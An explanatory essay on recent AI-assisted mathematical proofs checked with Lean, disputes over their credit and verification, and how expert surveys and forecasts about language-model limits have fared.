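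### What Lean checks

In May 2026, OpenAI shared a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, confirmed it in a companion paper, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What the Verified Erdős Proof Establishes*. People can't check every proof this way once models produce hundreds, so most of the later evidence depends on Lean, which checks proofs by computer.

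Lean is a programming language for proofs. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step in code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A proof with a false step fails the check, so it doesn't matter how often the model made mistakes along the way.

Lean can't establish that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. For example, the unsolved twin prime conjecture is that beyond every number there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. If a programmer wrote "p is prime or p + 2 is prime" by mistake, Lean would accept a short proof, because that statement follows from there being infinitely many primes, which the ancient Greeks knew. Someone also has to check that the code matches the written paper, and judge whether the result is new and worth having.

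### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The main equation can be arranged to give the outside force f that a flow requires:

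f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity. It is easy to choose a flow and calculate the force, but hard to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite and the force stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a shrinking, stretching vortex in which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel almost exactly. This settles the official problem, which allows a smooth outside force, but not whether a fluid's speed can become infinite without one.

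OpenAI says that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But in September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper.

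In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper's proof, which the Lean check doesn't verify.

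Outsiders can't check how the agents found the proof because OpenAI hasn't released the model. OpenAI says people played a considerable part. They suggested different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents onto Navier–Stokes after a success with the simpler Euler equations, and passed useful insights from group to group.

There is also a dispute about where the approach came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had already shown that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. They used Anthropic's models and, as Scientific American explains, an approach from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method. OpenAI denies this, saying neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work, but it can't rule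 out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The dispute affects how much of the discovery belongs to the model, though not whether the theorem is true.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

A month later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same internal model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give figures that allow a rough breakdown:

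| | Number | Share of published families |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | – |
| Families of results published | 372 | 100% |
| Complete solutions, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 63% |
| Solutions to special cases, by OpenAI's count | about 100 | 27% |
| Main results with a proof in Lean | about 156 | 42% |

When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the theorems in the Lean files matched the original problems. The other 58% of the main results had no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, and it revised 14 more. Those three are well under 1% of the total, but that share is a poor estimate of the true error rate because hardly anyone had read the rest.

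Outside review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs without Lean code. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

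A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. The collection includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. In late November, a number theorist said this result had simplified his work, although the proof was still unchecked and he didn't know whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, names him as Dongryul Kim. If the proof is wrong, anything he builds on it will fail too.

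The collection also contains a claim that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. A separate proof established this in November, as described below, but that doesn't show OpenAI's argument is sound.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat this claim as unverified until other people can use the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, a figure that also comes only from the company.

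### Counting the failures

The 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems the model attempted, and the complete solutions to about 6%. These aren't quite success rates, because a family can cover more than one result and OpenAI published only what it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Still, publishing the number of attempts was an improvement over August, when OpenAI presented ten results from an early version of Astra at under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out then that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

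If a model solved only 1% of 4,000 problems, its developer would still have 40 solutions to publish. This can work well in mathematics, because Lean can find the 40 sound proofs among thousands of bad ones. But if a laboratory needed a month to test each proposal, checking all 4,000 would take it 333 years. A 6% success rate on famous open problems is extraordinary by human standards, but we can't use it to judge how far to trust the next answer if nobody can check that answer.

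### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-verified result came from Anthropic. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeta function has zeros only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with a real part of 1/2.

The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, too many for people to check by reading. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and several separate programs checked the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day after the release. Their certificate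 covers the classical hypothesis, but not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. One verified case is enough to refute the claim that systems built on language models can never contribute mathematics that nobody has written down. Such a case doesn't show that a base model could do the same without further training, a chain of thought and the ability to run code. OpenAI's "groundbreaking results" in mathematics began only when it moved to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, so better prediction may have been necessary too.

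### New results from old ideas

The recent proofs give some support to a weaker version of the ceiling claim, that models find new results but not new ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten August results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. The Riemann proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found the substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

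But he credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end and admits he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, another Fields medallist, noted that no human fully understands the proof. Until someone does, it is hard to say whether those steps contain a new idea or a very long application of known ones.

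OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory illustrates the distinction. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem has two parts: to show that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics, and to show that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part only. Five physicists OpenAI had invited checked that the Lean code matched the problem, and accepted the result in November. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't released when they reported.

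The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans could have finished the proof by the 1990s. So in his view, the model contributed an enormous amount of skilled work to an existing programme. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved it soon, that would be strong evidence against the idea that models need an existing human programme to build on.

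Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and Stepanov's method had been available to them since 1969. If a system can finish what generations of experts left undone, any limit on it is much weaker than most proponents of the ceiling had in mind.

### Research without a proof checker

Outside mathematics, there is less evidence of discoveries by models, and it is more disputed. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a research group in Copenhagen objects, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Even if the group is right, the enzymes may work as Anthropic describes. But a model given specialists' unpublished findings has much less left to discover, and only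 a full record of what Claude was given would show how much it added.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided leaked answers by using research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two of these questions, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

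Engineering gives an agent constant feedback, because a program crashes or a test fails, and developers can train models on that feedback. No program can check whether an experiment answers its question. The two rejections fit this explanation, but two is a very small sample. An agent whose work was good enough half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such trials. The original authors know their questions better than anyone else, but they may prefer their own way of answering them. A larger trial could give independent reviewers a mix of human and agent papers without telling them which was which.

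## What experts expect and how their forecasts have fared

Experts who accept the same proofs and experiments still disagree about how far language models can go. Surveys can measure how common some of their views are, but most surveys are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), not whether next-token prediction has a ceiling. AGI is roughly a system that matches people at almost all intellectual work.

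### What two surveys asked

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The society surveyed its community for a report by a panel of 24 researchers and received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research.

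That is a much weaker claim than saying that next-token prediction imposes a ceiling. A respondent could give this answer because they expected developers to run out of text or money, or because they thought a language model also needed a long-term memory, which a model that writes one token at a time could still have. The question also covered every current approach to AI, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning on checked answers counted as scaling. AAAI published the results in March 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old.

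The survey also found support for symbolic methods, which manipulate symbols by fixed rules, as algebra and logic do. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would take at least 50% symbolic techniques. Only slightly over 55% of respondents answered these questions, so the 61.8% is about 160 people. It is also unclear how to measure the symbolic share. If a language model writes a proof and the proof checker Lean checks every step, the share could be tiny or half, depending on what one counts.

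The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

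The year 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The chance of that is 80%, and the chance of arrival by 2050 if it does is 50%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The panel also didn't have to say how the system would work, so we can't infer from its forecast whether language models have a ceiling.

The two surveys reached different kinds of experts. In *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists and 97 were research staff at think tanks.

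Small differences in wording can also change what an answer means. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question that asked forecasters what percentage of panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid". The institute had reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. But a forecaster who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects all the panelists to agree on whether it happened, should think the most likely share choosing "rapid" is 0%. The institute corrected its wording but said its main findings were unaffected.

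### LeCun's alternative to predicting tokens

LeCun left Meta after 12 years and launched AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, with a reported $1 billion of seed funding. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on a July 2026 talk in which he said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence. He has supported this view by pointing to how errors accumulate and how much a child sees, but he also has an alternative design of his own.

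In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network called an encoder turns what the model sees into a vector. A second network uses that vector to predict the vector for something the model hasn't seen, such as the next second of a video. In a simple version, training minimises

loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the visible part, y the hidden part, E the encoder and P the predictor. A model that predicts raw video has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move. The encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the fact that a car is braking. But if the encoder gave every scene the same vector, the loss would be zero and the model would have learned nothing, so developers need extra measures to prevent this. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a Meta model of this kind, learned to move specific objects on command without having seen them before, according to Transformer's *Scaling works.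 These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

The robot successfully used a world model to act, but the task was short. Transformer notes that planning by simulating actions currently works only on fairly short, specific tasks. The robot's success is also not evidence that a JEPA can write software or prove theorems, where language models are strongest.

Leaving out detail in this way may matter less for text than for video, because a written sentence already omits most of that detail. Language models also form abstract concepts in their middle layers, as Anthropic's study of Claude's workspace found, even though they are scored only on tokens during training.

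### What others think is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, wants AI to use explicit symbols. His *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* traces a debate of nearly 70 years between people who treat thinking as a kind of algebra and people who prefer more brain-like networks. He told Communications of the ACM that the human mind combines fast, automatic processing, which language models resemble, with deliberate reasoning closer to classical AI. He recommends exploring that combination but doesn't expect it to be enough. Language models that run Python or submit proofs to Lean already combine the two to some extent. Marcus could cite their success as support for his view, though a next-token predictor still writes the programs and proofs.

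Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn from what people have written instead of from the consequences of their own actions. He doesn't oppose scale, and argued in his essay on the "bitter lesson" that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to copy human thinking. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly answers his objection, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But people choose the problems, and a released model's weights normally stay fixed, so it doesn't keep learning from its work. The AAAI panel's chapter on robots and other embodied systems also argues that an agent can't learn how to act just by watching, but adds that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes.

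Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field is returning to research, "just with big computers", now that the scale is so big. He expects the next gains to come from that research, which could include a new training method for language models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that he would bet on another new architecture bringing as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs, an older recurrent design. Marcus quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and contrasts it with Altman's claim 14 months earlier to know how to build AGI. The title overstates the quoted remark, because expecting a better architecture doesn't imply that transformers can't reach AGI. Developers also trained LSTM language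 models to predict the next token, so the switch to transformers that Altman uses as his comparison didn't change the training objective.

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, told the Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty that can't be solved quickly. Landymore also reports, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, that Bengio called stalled progress "a minority scenario". A difficulty that takes years to solve would cause a plateau rather than a permanent ceiling.

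Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI sees better compression as the source of new abilities. If a model gives a token a probability of p, a program can use the model to store that token in about −log₂ p bits. When OpenAI's log-perplexity on its code fell from 0.91 to 0.76, the storage needed for 1,000 tokens of that code therefore fell from about 1,310 bits to 1,100. To save those bits, the model has to find patterns that its predecessor missed. Some of these may be methods that also solve new problems, but others may be more like Kepler's ellipses, which compress planetary orbits very well but don't include force.

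### Predictions that people can now check

Marcus made his best-known prediction in Nautilus in March 2022, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. His examples included a system that labelled an apple as an iPod because someone had attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* took him to mean that deep learning could not progress further. If he did, he was wrong, because GPT-4 arrived a year later and models have since helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

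Marcus says his essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, and that scaling hasn't done so. On that reading, the prediction hasn't been proved wrong, but it has no deadline. Later progress also doesn't show that scaling alone would have been enough, because developers added reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools.

LeCun made a more testable prediction in a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. He said that even a far more powerful model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Later chatbots gave the right answer, but people had discussed the example online by then, so a fair test would need new objects and less familiar situations. His argument was weak from the start, though, because a model can infer facts that its text never states. Othello-GPT, for example, worked out the colours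 of the tiles from lists of moves that named only the squares.

Forecasting panels give a more systematic record. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in 2022 on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than the forecasters, especially the superforecasters, expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

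The Forecasting Research Institute published the other forecasts below between 2025 and 2026. One is about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the institute found even more surprising than the benchmark scores (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the Olympiad: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | 2022 | Reached in July 2025 |
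| Best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test: 14% (median expert) | November–December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours (median expert) | April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. According to a note below the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 solved five problems in a set of only 15. Earlier models had already solved three between them. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time.

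In the last row, METR's measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. It would have to double about every seven months to reach the forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December. That is close to the trend since 2019, but the horizon had recently been doubling about every four months, so the experts seem to have expected the faster growth to end almost at once.

The benchmark, Olympiad and programming forecasts were too low, and by May 2026 a model had nearly reached the time horizon that the median expert expected by December. But these results aren't independent evidence of how experts err, because the same improvement in mathematical training could explain the surprises on MATH and at the Olympiad. The forecasts also mostly concern tasks whose answers a program can check, and such tasks suit reinforcement learning.

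Optimists have also made wrong forecasts, sometimes about ordinary work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus opened his 2022 Nautilus essay with this as a failed forecast, and pointed out that radiology systems relied mostly on images and made little or no use of the written notes on a patient's history. Hinton may have been thinking of reading scans as a single task, but a radiologist's work includes much that a test of image recognition doesn't measure.

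Both sides can be wrong about the same technology, as an older example shows. In the late 1950s, the New York Times described Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network, as the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk, write and be conscious. By 1971, most of the field had abandoned neural networks for hand-written rules, but all of today's large language models are based on neural networks.

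### Interests and moving definitions

Many of the people quoted here have money or a reputation at stake. LeCun's investors are paying for an alternative to language models, and Marcus has for years argued against relying on scaling. Altman and Pachocki lead a company whose investors expect rapid progress. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the spending companies were proposing, as Landymore reports. These interests are a reason to check each person's predictions, but they don't show who is right.

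Forecasts that seem to conflict may also be about different things. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 post defines AGI as beating a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote requires top human performance. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that its forecasters' expected dates have moved slightly closer, but those dates are for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding. Such an AI could arrive decades before one that also outperforms most lawyers, teachers and accountants.

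Experts disagree widely even when they share a definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A poll of such forecasts can't establish a ceiling, particularly when the same experts have underestimated what models would do within a year or two. A specific prediction is more useful. In his table example, LeCun named a task, a kind of training and a result he said would never come, so other people could check the prediction and find that it was wrong.
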